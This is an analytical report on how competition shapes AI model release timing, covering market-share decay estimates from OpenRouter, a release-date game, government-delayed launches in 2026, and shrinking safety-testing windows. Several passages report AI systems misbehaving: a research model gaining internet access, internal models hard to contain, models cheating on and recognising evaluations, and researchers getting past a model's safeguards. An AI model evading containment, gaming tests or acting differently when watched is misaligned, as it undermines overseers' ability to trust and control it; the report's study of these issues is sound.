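The split depends on the assumption about older versions. Using only versions at least a year old for comparison lowers the rivals' part to 53%, although few such versions exist. If customers are assumed to switch more easily between models from the same company, the part due to the developer's own releases rises to about a third, with rivals still at 79%. (The two can add up to more than 100% because a version's own appeal can rise and offset some of the loss.) A successor can have a large effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor. Anthropic had clearly replaced its own product, although rivals also released comparable models in those weeks.

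### The decay formula

Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of the decline with a short formula:

rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is buyers' sensitivity to capability, s is the version's market share, and g is the yearly growth in rivals' capability. An unchanged version loses share faster when buyers care more about capability or rivals improve faster. The term 1 − s appears because a version can only lose share to other products.

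The estimated θ is 2.74, so an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a version's share by about 15. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year (g), and a typical frontier version held 1.6% of the market. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03, or 2.78 log points a year, which would halve the share every 13 weeks. The accounting method, which uses neither θ nor g, gives a yearly loss to all other products of 2.56 log points.

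The formula also predicts different rates for different uses of AI. It does well on average across the 12 uses that OpenRouter tracks, but individual predictions are less accurate. In programming, share fell 38% faster than predicted. In translation, the formula predicts a steady decline, but the data show none.

### What a four-week delay costs

Suppose a model's share falls by 0.070 log points a week after release. Over its whole life, the model will accumulate as much share as if it had kept its opening share for 14.3 weeks (1 ÷ 0.070) and then lost all of it.

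If the developer waits four weeks and its rivals don't change their plans, the rivals will have improved by the time the model is released. The model therefore opens with the share it would have had after four weeks on sale, which is e^(−0.28), or 76%, of the original opening share. Its share then declines at the same rate, so its cumulative share is equivalent to 10.8 weeks at the original opening share. The delay reduces cumulative share by 1 − e^(−0.28) ≈ 0.24, or about a quarter.

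This illustration does not measure what any company has lost by waiting. It leaves out the slow first weeks after launch and counts market share instead of revenue. In a growing market, the weeks at the end of a model's life bring in more revenue than their share suggests. The same delay costs 15% to 18% of the model's lifetime revenue if the market grows as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, and 8% if it grows as fast as OpenRouter, which is growing much faster. The developer also keeps selling its previous model while it waits, and may use the time to improve the new one.

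Even so, the example shows why a company might be reluctant to add a month of testing. The cost varies a great deal with what customers use the model for. The table shows the same calculation for each use, based on the decline in a frontier version's share of that use's tokens.

| Use | Part of classified tokens | Time to lose half | Cost of a four-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 28% |
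| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 18% |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 14% |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 9% |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 7% |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline | None |

A company that sells mainly to programmers therefore has the most to lose from waiting. It also needs revenue soon after launch. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a 60% profit margin, a version can pay for itself only if its annualized revenue reaches about three times its development cost within a month of launch.

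### Waiting alone and waiting together

Most of the loss in the example comes from assuming that rivals keep to their plans. If every closed-model developer stopped improving, each would lose only 0.53 log points a year by the formula, all of it to open-weight alternatives. A four-week delay would then reduce a model's cumulative share by about 4% instead of 24%.

A leading developer with 27% of the market would lose 87% of its share after one year if it alone stopped releasing models, a rate of 2.07 log points a year. If all the closed-model developers stopped together, each would lose about 41% of its share.

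The figures for a joint stop are probably too low. Zhang and colleagues represent open-weight alternatives with a catch-all category of free services and minor models. But DeepSeek and Moonshot sell open-weight models on OpenRouter as ordinary paid products, so they count among the rivals that would have to stop. If only American companies paused, the Chinese developers would take more business. On the other hand, the formula assumes that open-weight models would keep improving at the same pace even without new closed models to learn from.

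These numbers fit what Anthropic has told investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Losing sales is a sufficient reason for that position, though a company can have others.

However, a delay harms the developer less than it harms the model. When a company's own release puts it ahead of the other leading developers, its lead in capability shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or only 4% to 5% in four weeks. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra revenue from such a lead did not measurably fall over the following year, because the company earns it through later versions. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a developer with a good research programme could recover from a month's delay, even if the delayed model never did.

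### A game about release dates

Zhang and colleagues also built a model of release timing. In it, two equally good developers draw on a research frontier that advances at a fixed speed. Every month, each developer decides whether to release a version at the frontier or let its current one age. Each release has a fixed cost for work such as testing, safety measures and preparing to serve customers. The developers aim to maximise profit, and customers choose between them in the way inferred from the OpenRouter data.

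The table compares the two competitors with a cartel, which sets both release schedules to maximise joint profit, and with a planner, who also counts the benefit to customers. Costs are percentages of the market's annual revenue.

| Cost of a release | Competitors' releases per firm per year | Cartel's | Planner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
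| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

Competitors release between about 10% and 50% more often than a cartel would. At the lowest cost, competition shortens each firm's interval from three months to two. In the game, research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the result supports the claim that competition brings releases forward but does not imply that it speeds up research. The result is theoretical and covers only two firms that care only about profit. At costs between 1% and 3% of revenue, the game has no stable solution of the kind Zhang and colleagues looked for, because each firm keeps wanting to change its plan in response to the other.

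In these results, the cost of a release has more effect than competition on how often firms release models. Raising that cost from 0.4% to 0.6% of revenue cuts each competitor's releases from six a year to four, the same number the cartel chooses at the lower cost. When each release costs more, a firm saves up its improvements and launches them together.

The planner's schedule is the least certain because Zhang and colleagues could not determine precisely how strongly customers respond to price. A higher estimate of that response cuts the planner's releases from 12 a year to 6, with a loss of 0.6%. The planner releases more often than the competitors under either estimate.

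When the game has a solution, the two developers take turns in the lead and never release in the same month. Customers' responses make alternating more profitable than matching the rival step by step, because a developer gains more market share by jumping ahead than it loses by falling behind. In the estimated market, a developer with a 27% share rises to 46% if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of equal rivals, and drops to 14% if it falls equally far behind. Each firm releases one or two months after the other when release costs are low, and five or six months after when they are high.

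The game gives each firm only one product, so it can't represent a company that sells several models at different prices. For example, Nolan reported that on September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of each other. These were cheaper models, not major advances in capability.

### One week after a rival

Anthropic had the largest revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace in 106 of the 116 weeks up to May 2026. It released eight of the 30 frontier versions that entered the marketplace in that period, and the median of those eight arrived one week after a rival's frontier release.

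That gap is shorter than would be expected by chance. The other 22 releases came about once every five weeks. If they were scattered at random, an Anthropic release on a random date would typically have come three or four weeks after the most recent one. Anthropic would also have had a motive to respond quickly. Customers switch slowly, and only about an eighth of their eventual response to a change in the available models comes in the first week. A developer with a finished model in reserve can therefore let a rival release first and lose very little.

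The dates don't prove that Anthropic was responding to its rivals, as Zhang and colleagues seem to assume. No company can train a frontier model in a week, so at most Anthropic chose when to launch a model it had already built. It may have set the date long before, or the rival may have heard about Anthropic's plans and hurried to launch first. Releases may also bunch together because developers receive new chips at about the same time or aim for the same conferences. With only eight cases, dated only to the week, a few different dates could change the median a good deal.

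Anthropic's earlier launch plans would show whether it was responding to rivals' releases, as OpenAI's published plans did for o3-mini. Without those plans, one could measure the gap from each Anthropic release to the next rival release. If that gap were as short as the gap from a rival release to Anthropic's next one, bunching of releases would be a better explanation than a response by Anthropic.

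### Too little investment, or too much speed?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little in improving their models, but in analyses that include disaster risk, such as Gan's, developers move too fast. The conclusions differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues leave out the harm from accidents.

Their argument compares two reasons a developer may invest the wrong amount in improving its model. A better model takes profit from rivals, which the developer counts as a gain even though for society it is only a transfer. This gives the developer a reason to invest too much. It also has a reason to invest too little, because it ignores the benefit customers get but don't pay for. With the market shares in the data, the profit taken from rivals comes to 74% of this unpaid benefit. The benefit is larger because some customers switch from free or open-weight models, and their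 gain takes no profit from any rival.

Suppose an improvement gives customers $100 of benefit that they don't pay for and takes $74 from rivals. The developer then undervalues the improvement by $26 and invests too little. If the improvement also imposes an expected harm of more than $26 on people outside the market, the developer overvalues it and invests too much. Under other estimates of price sensitivity and profit margins, the rivals' loss is anywhere from 15% to 89% of the customers' benefit, so the harm above which the developer invests too much could be anywhere from $11 to $85.

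The calculation therefore can't show that a faster race would make society better off. Even a modest chance of catastrophe from powerful AI would put the harm far above $85. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can accept the conclusion, but only if they also accept the assumption that rivals don't change their plans when one developer invests more.

### Customers who don't switch so easily

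OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch models, so it doesn't represent most of the market. It leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and users of apps such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect these companies to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, because they have to test a new model before building it into their systems. They expect app users to switch at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, since the developer usually changes the default model for everyone on release day. But app users are moving to a new model from the same developer, so this puts little pressure on the developer to release before a rival does.

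In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud. They found frequent turnover among the leading models, but most firms still concentrated their use on one model. These firms can change supplier, though presumably they don't every time a better model is released. The balance between suppliers can still shift within months. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

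A newer model can also gain share without taking any customers from an older one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found in earlier OpenRouter data that some releases mainly attract new users, while others mainly draw demand away from competing models. In a market that grows twelvefold in a year, a model could lose most of its share just because new users choose other models. This probably isn't the main explanation, because in records from 277 applications, frontier versions lost share within individual applications almost as fast as across the whole platform.

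Zhang and colleagues don't report government customers separately. A ministry that orders a national model under a multi-year contract is unlikely to buy through OpenRouter and can't change supplier quickly. Some public bodies also want AI for work in which models keep their share longest. Ticino, for example, uses Apertus for translation, the only use in which frontier versions didn't lose share during their first year. A state-backed developer with customers like these would lose little by releasing a month late, unless its government sets its own deadlines, as South Korea's does.

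## Releases held back by governments or companies

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models, or stopped work on them, at least five times between April and October 2026. The US government was involved in two of these delays. Developers should be very reluctant to delay a release if waiting a month sets them back as much as the marketplace data suggest.

| Model or work affected | Dates in 2026 | Who decided | Length |
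|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From April | Anthropic | About two months until the public got a similar model |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | August | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | 11 days |

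Security fears prompted all five decisions to hold back a release. The cases show that a developer can wait when a model looks dangerous, but not whether it would wait for a more routine reason, such as an unfinished test. They also can't show how often pressure to release leads a company to decide against a delay, because those decisions leave no public record.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not put it on general sale. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find flaws before criminals did. Anthropic gave access to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations,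 according to the update log on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model but announced no plans to sell it. Two months later, on June 9, it released a version to the public, Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic had doubled the staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, was also limited to vetted organisations. Anthropic therefore held back the model's hacking ability for much longer than its other abilities.

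The restriction doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's sales. In April, the company passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, with models it was already selling. The restriction also didn't keep Mythos from competitors, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google were Glasswing partners.

### A head start for defenders

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, used a formal model to study how long a developer should let defenders use a new AI model before releasing it to the public. Defenders, the people who fix software, have to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on which AI model it has. During the defenders' head start,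 attackers have only the previous AI model.

A step with a weekly success rate of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance that attackers with Mythos Preview find a flaw at 31%, and the weekly chance that they turn it into an exploit at 26%. These attackers therefore need an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation gives the following averages for a single flaw under each release policy, excluding exploits that attackers derive from the shipped patch.

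| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Claude Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A public release speeds up both attackers and defenders but helps attackers more, since most of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is in attacking skills. On average, defenders finish first only when they alone have the new model.

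In the full game, the developer weighs the harm to defenders against a weekly penalty for delay. The best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks when the two sides contest two flaws at once, and 12 weeks when they contest only one. The 24-week head start cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release.

These lengths are the least reliable part of the result. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and chose one that made the best window neither zero nor endless. A higher cost would shorten the window. GPT-5.1, playing five different experts, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. The case for giving defenders some head start is stronger. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials for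 each of four successive model upgrades.

Landolt and colleagues treat Project Glasswing as a real example of the strategy. They cite Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic waited long enough, because the game doesn't include safeguards. Fable 5 arrived after about two months, well short of 24 weeks, but its safeguards are supposed to stop attackers from using its hacking ability. If they work, the defenders' head start continued after June.

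It also has no rival developers, which matters more here. A head start ends when another company releases a model equally good at hacking. By June 26, less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI had a model that it considered competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. A developer that waited 24 weeks alone would also lose about four-fifths of its model's lifetime market share, if the marketplace estimates hold for a delay that long. Open-weight models allow a longer head start, since they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A window as long as Landolt and colleagues recommend therefore looks practical only if the closest competitors wait too.

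### The executive order and the Fable 5 suspension

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under this framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

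Before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It imposed the controls on June 12, three days after Anthropic released the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Fable 5 returned on July 1. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did very little to limit access to dangerous capabilities, though Anthropic was defending its own product. The episode also gave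 South Korea a reason to build its own cybersecurity model.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was off the market. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

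The GPT-5.6 preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI submitted names, and officials gave their views on them. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which introduced the strongest of the three versions, OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default but called it "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman had told staff much the same, according to The Information. OpenAI seems to have accepted a short delay to avoid a longer one, which suggests it was in a hurry to release the model.

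During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. All three versions went on general sale on July 9. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

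June 26 counts as the model's release date because the first customers had it then, so the request postponed only the general release. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that people would spend two more weeks attacking the model's safeguards before the public launch. If OpenAI would have done that testing anyway, the request delayed the general release by less than the 13 days that the dates suggest.

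### Did OpenAI lose ground?

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, four days into the preview (Sankrityayan, 2026, *July 2026 AI Releases*), and restored Fable 5 the next day. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8, according to the newsletter codingwithroby. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, the same day as OpenAI's public launch (Tuck, 2026).

Only Fable 5 seriously threatened OpenAI's position at the top. The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) judged that the new Grok and Muse Spark were not quite at the cutting edge, though they were competitive or nearly so on performance for the price. Fable 5 was also unavailable for the first five days of the preview. The government had in effect made both leading companies wait during those days, so the case provides little evidence of what OpenAI would have lost by waiting alone.

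On the night OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would launch on July 9, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.5 was coming, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). Grok 4.5 came out a day before GPT-5.6. SpaceXAI may have chosen that day to release first, but the model must already have been close to finished, so OpenAI's announcement moved Grok 4.5's launch by a few days at most.

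Customer data show no clear damage to OpenAI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 39.5% of American businesses paid OpenAI in June and 42.4% paid Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put the July figures at 39.7% and 43.5%. OpenAI fell further behind, but the gap grew more slowly in July, by about 0.9 percentage points, than in June, when it grew by 1.5 points and the preview took up only the last five days.

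GPT-5.6 Sol also sold well once it was available. Among a more technical sample of businesses, Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much revenue as Sol in July, although Fable 5 was on sale all month and Sol was generally available for just over three weeks. Fable 5 cost roughly twice as much per token, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian concluded that many businesses did not think the extra performance was worth the price. Price evidently mattered more to these customers than which model they could buy first.

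Data from Slash, another payments company, look worse for OpenAI. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports that Anthropic retook the lead in card spending from OpenAI that month. But the comparison is with June, when Anthropic was without its best model for more than half the month, so Anthropic's recovery explains the change at least as well as OpenAI's delay does.

These figures could still miss a small loss. The marketplace estimates suggest that a model loses about 12% of its lifetime market share if its developer holds it back for 13 days. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in monthly data on whole companies, particularly when OpenAI was still selling its older models to everyone and the new one to its preview partners.

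### Approval without published rules

Critics object less to the delays than to how the government decided on them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Fortune that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Roytburg and Nolan explain that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government favour one company over another, and the loser has no legal remedy.

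The White House rejects this description. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the executive order and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

This describes the order fairly, but not how officials behaved. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it leaves agencies' other powers in place, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. A company whose main rival has just lost its best model overnight has good reason to treat a government request as more than a request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI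 Safety's *AISN #76*.

The lack of rules creates two problems for competition. Developers can't plan a launch around a review of unknown length. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials had good reasons for treating companies differently, as when Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days and GPT-5.6 waited for 13. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process", while Anthropic went further and called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Each company would lose less by waiting if its rivals had to wait too.

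### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its work on models twice, and nobody outside the company is known to have required either pause. On August 18, it announced that it was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). During this period, it was also tightening the security of GPT-6 Astra. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

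OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes after the second pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews could lengthen the time between the end of training and the first sale.

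Competition evidently doesn't always keep a leading developer from pausing its work. But both pauses were short, and neither stopped OpenAI from selling models. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after the second pause began. A company with finished models in reserve can keep to its launch schedule while its research is paused. Any commercial cost of the pause would come later, if it delayed a model whose planned release date outsiders never knew.

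### Stronger models that nobody can buy

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that by late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

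Employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Anthropic's own loss curve, though, confirms that the company had stronger models in reserve. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but also that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The latter point is reasonable, since the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause involved a research model.

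If companies hold models for longer and longer, release dates will understate how fast they are developing them. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 60 days and always releases it 30 days later. Its releases are also 60 days apart, so outsiders see the true pace a month late. If each model instead needs 20 more days of preparation before release than the previous one, releases are 80 days apart, even though development hasn't slowed. If the developer then starts finishing a model every 40 days while the delays keep growing by 20 days, releases are 60 days apart, the same as when it finished a model every 60 days with a constant delay.

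A release may have been held back in 2026. Epoch AI's index shows a new leader in June, when Fable 5 came out, but Anthropic had a model of the same class in April. The roughly steady interval between new leaders could therefore hide faster development.

Release dates can also make development look faster than it was. If Buck is right that companies cut the wait between training and release to almost nothing after GPT-4 and o1, releases sped up more than development did. Part of the acceleration in 2024 and 2025 would then come from companies releasing models they had been holding back, and part of any slowdown after 2026 could come from companies holding models back again.

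## What the pace of releases means for testing and regulation

Outside testers say they now get days to test a new model, when they used to get weeks or months. Their accounts are the most direct evidence that fast releases reduce testing time, but they come from a few people, most of them anonymous.

### Less time with each model

The best-known account of shortened safety testing is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published on April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3. The article cites eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that GPT-4's testers had about six months, while some of o3's had less than a week, as Swan recounts in *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*.

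The six-month figure covers nearly the whole period in which anyone could have tested GPT-4, since OpenAI finished pretraining it about seven months before release. The "less than a week" figure is the time some individual testers got. METR had three weeks with o3 and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further capabilities or risks. The time available for outside testing therefore fell from months to weeks, and for some testers to days.

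A short test can miss dangerous capabilities. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites one source who said that testers found such capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months.

Testers don't always get the finished model. METR tested an earlier *checkpoint* of OpenAI's o3, a version saved during development. A former OpenAI employee called testing on earlier versions bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final product. Outsiders could confirm that only by testing the final product too.

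Accounts differ on why OpenAI hurried. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said it wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, while Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* mentions DeepSeek instead. One tester told the Financial Times that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", though testers may not know who set their deadline or why. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 and was months behind its own plan, which may have created as much pressure as any rival did.

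In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests, according to a source quoted by Windows Central. This account is clearer evidence of a deadline, though not of the reason for it.

The newer evidence is thinner. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that "some testers" get far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. It doesn't say how many testers, or which companies they were testing for. Even those days may allow less testing than they seem to because, according to the article, testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. If five teams share a connection and each could use its full capacity, a seven-day window gives each team the equivalent of less than a day and a half.

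Testing has also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Buying 20 for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

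Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced all these problems to the fact that companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may also have a conflict of interest when the developers they test pay them. Evaluators themselves have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when a tester should step aside.

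### Can better tools make up the time?

Testing can take less time without getting worse. Developers can automate tests that people once ran by hand, run many at once and reuse them on the next model. OpenAI's researchers already hand much of their work to AI agents, presumably including some testing.

However, a developer would have to publish how many tests it ran on each model, how long they took and what they missed to show that faster tests are equally thorough. Often even the length of testing isn't public. Sam Altman has acknowledged that safety work takes time, writing in September 2026 that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs" and that progress should be slower than it could be, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

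Some tests are getting longer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), including tests of models released up to October 2025. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, comparable to the difference between an hour and a full working week. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, so the tests had to include longer tasks. AISI also measures how much a model helps people with real work, sometimes in a laboratory, and faster computers do little to shorten an experiment with human volunteers.

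AISI studied more than 30 systems in those two years, or about 15 a year. In 2026, nine leading developers were together on course to release about 45 models that beat their own previous best. To test every such model, AISI would have to test about three times as many systems a year. But a new model takes the overall lead only about seven times a year, so AISI could test each new leader at its old pace and still have time for others.

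Testing only the leaders would be risky, because a slightly weaker model with poor safeguards can do more harm than the best model with good ones. AISI found that safeguards varied between models and that every system it tested had vulnerabilities.

Extra time would not solve every problem. Chan also told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A tester with six months would still have to work out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

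### Testing during training

Some evaluators want to test models while developers are still training them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 that happened during their own testing. A test just before launch is too late to prevent such harm, and it misses any model the company decides not to sell.

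Starting tests earlier would also make them less dependent on launch dates. A team that has been testing a model for three months has less to do in the last week before launch, so a rival's sudden release matters less. But an early version may lack abilities or safeguards that the final one has, so somebody still has to check the finished model, even if that check is shorter.

METR found that nine of the 12 companies with published safety policies in December 2025 had set out when to run their own evaluations, typically during training as well as before and after deployment. The exceptions were Cohere, Nvidia and xAI. Only eight policies included conditions for stopping development, and xAI's was not one of them.

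*Embedded evaluators* would give outsiders the same early view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving an outside team continuous access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

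Unlike banks, which can't dismiss their supervisors, AI companies could ask embedded evaluators to leave. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the arrangement would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they made firm, public commitments. Even so, embedded evaluators could see how many days a test took and whether anyone cancelled one, information that the debate about competition and testing lacks.

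### Legal deadlines and the release calendar

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws that set fixed timetables for incident reports or audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

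The table compares these timetables with how often the two leading developers release flagship models. From January to late September 2026, Anthropic released one every 33 days on average and OpenAI one every 44. Dividing each period in the timetables by those intervals gives the expected number of new flagships. The table also includes the voluntary federal framework under President Trump's June 2026 executive order.

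| Rule | Period | New Anthropic flagships | New OpenAI flagships |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, incident report | 72 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| California, incident report | 15 days | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Federal framework, government access before release | Up to 30 days | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Illinois, independent audit | 1 year | 11 | 8 |

The deadlines for reporting incidents are short enough to be useful. Under New York's rule, the state would usually hear of a problem before the developer released its next flagship. Under California's, Anthropic would have a nearly even chance of releasing another flagship before the state heard. Both deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident, so slow detection could easily cause a longer delay than slow reporting.

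At a pace of one new Anthropic flagship every 33 days, a full 30-day government review of each would leave officials about three days between models. The review of GPT-5.6 took 13 days, and reviews of that length would leave about 20.

Annual audits have the most trouble keeping up with releases. Suppose an auditor finishes work at Anthropic on January 15, 2028, and returns a year later. At the 2026 pace, the company will have released 11 flagships, which will have been on sale for about six months on average. A typical frontier model loses more than three quarters of its share of revenue on OpenRouter in that time, so the auditor would mostly be examining models that customers had already left.

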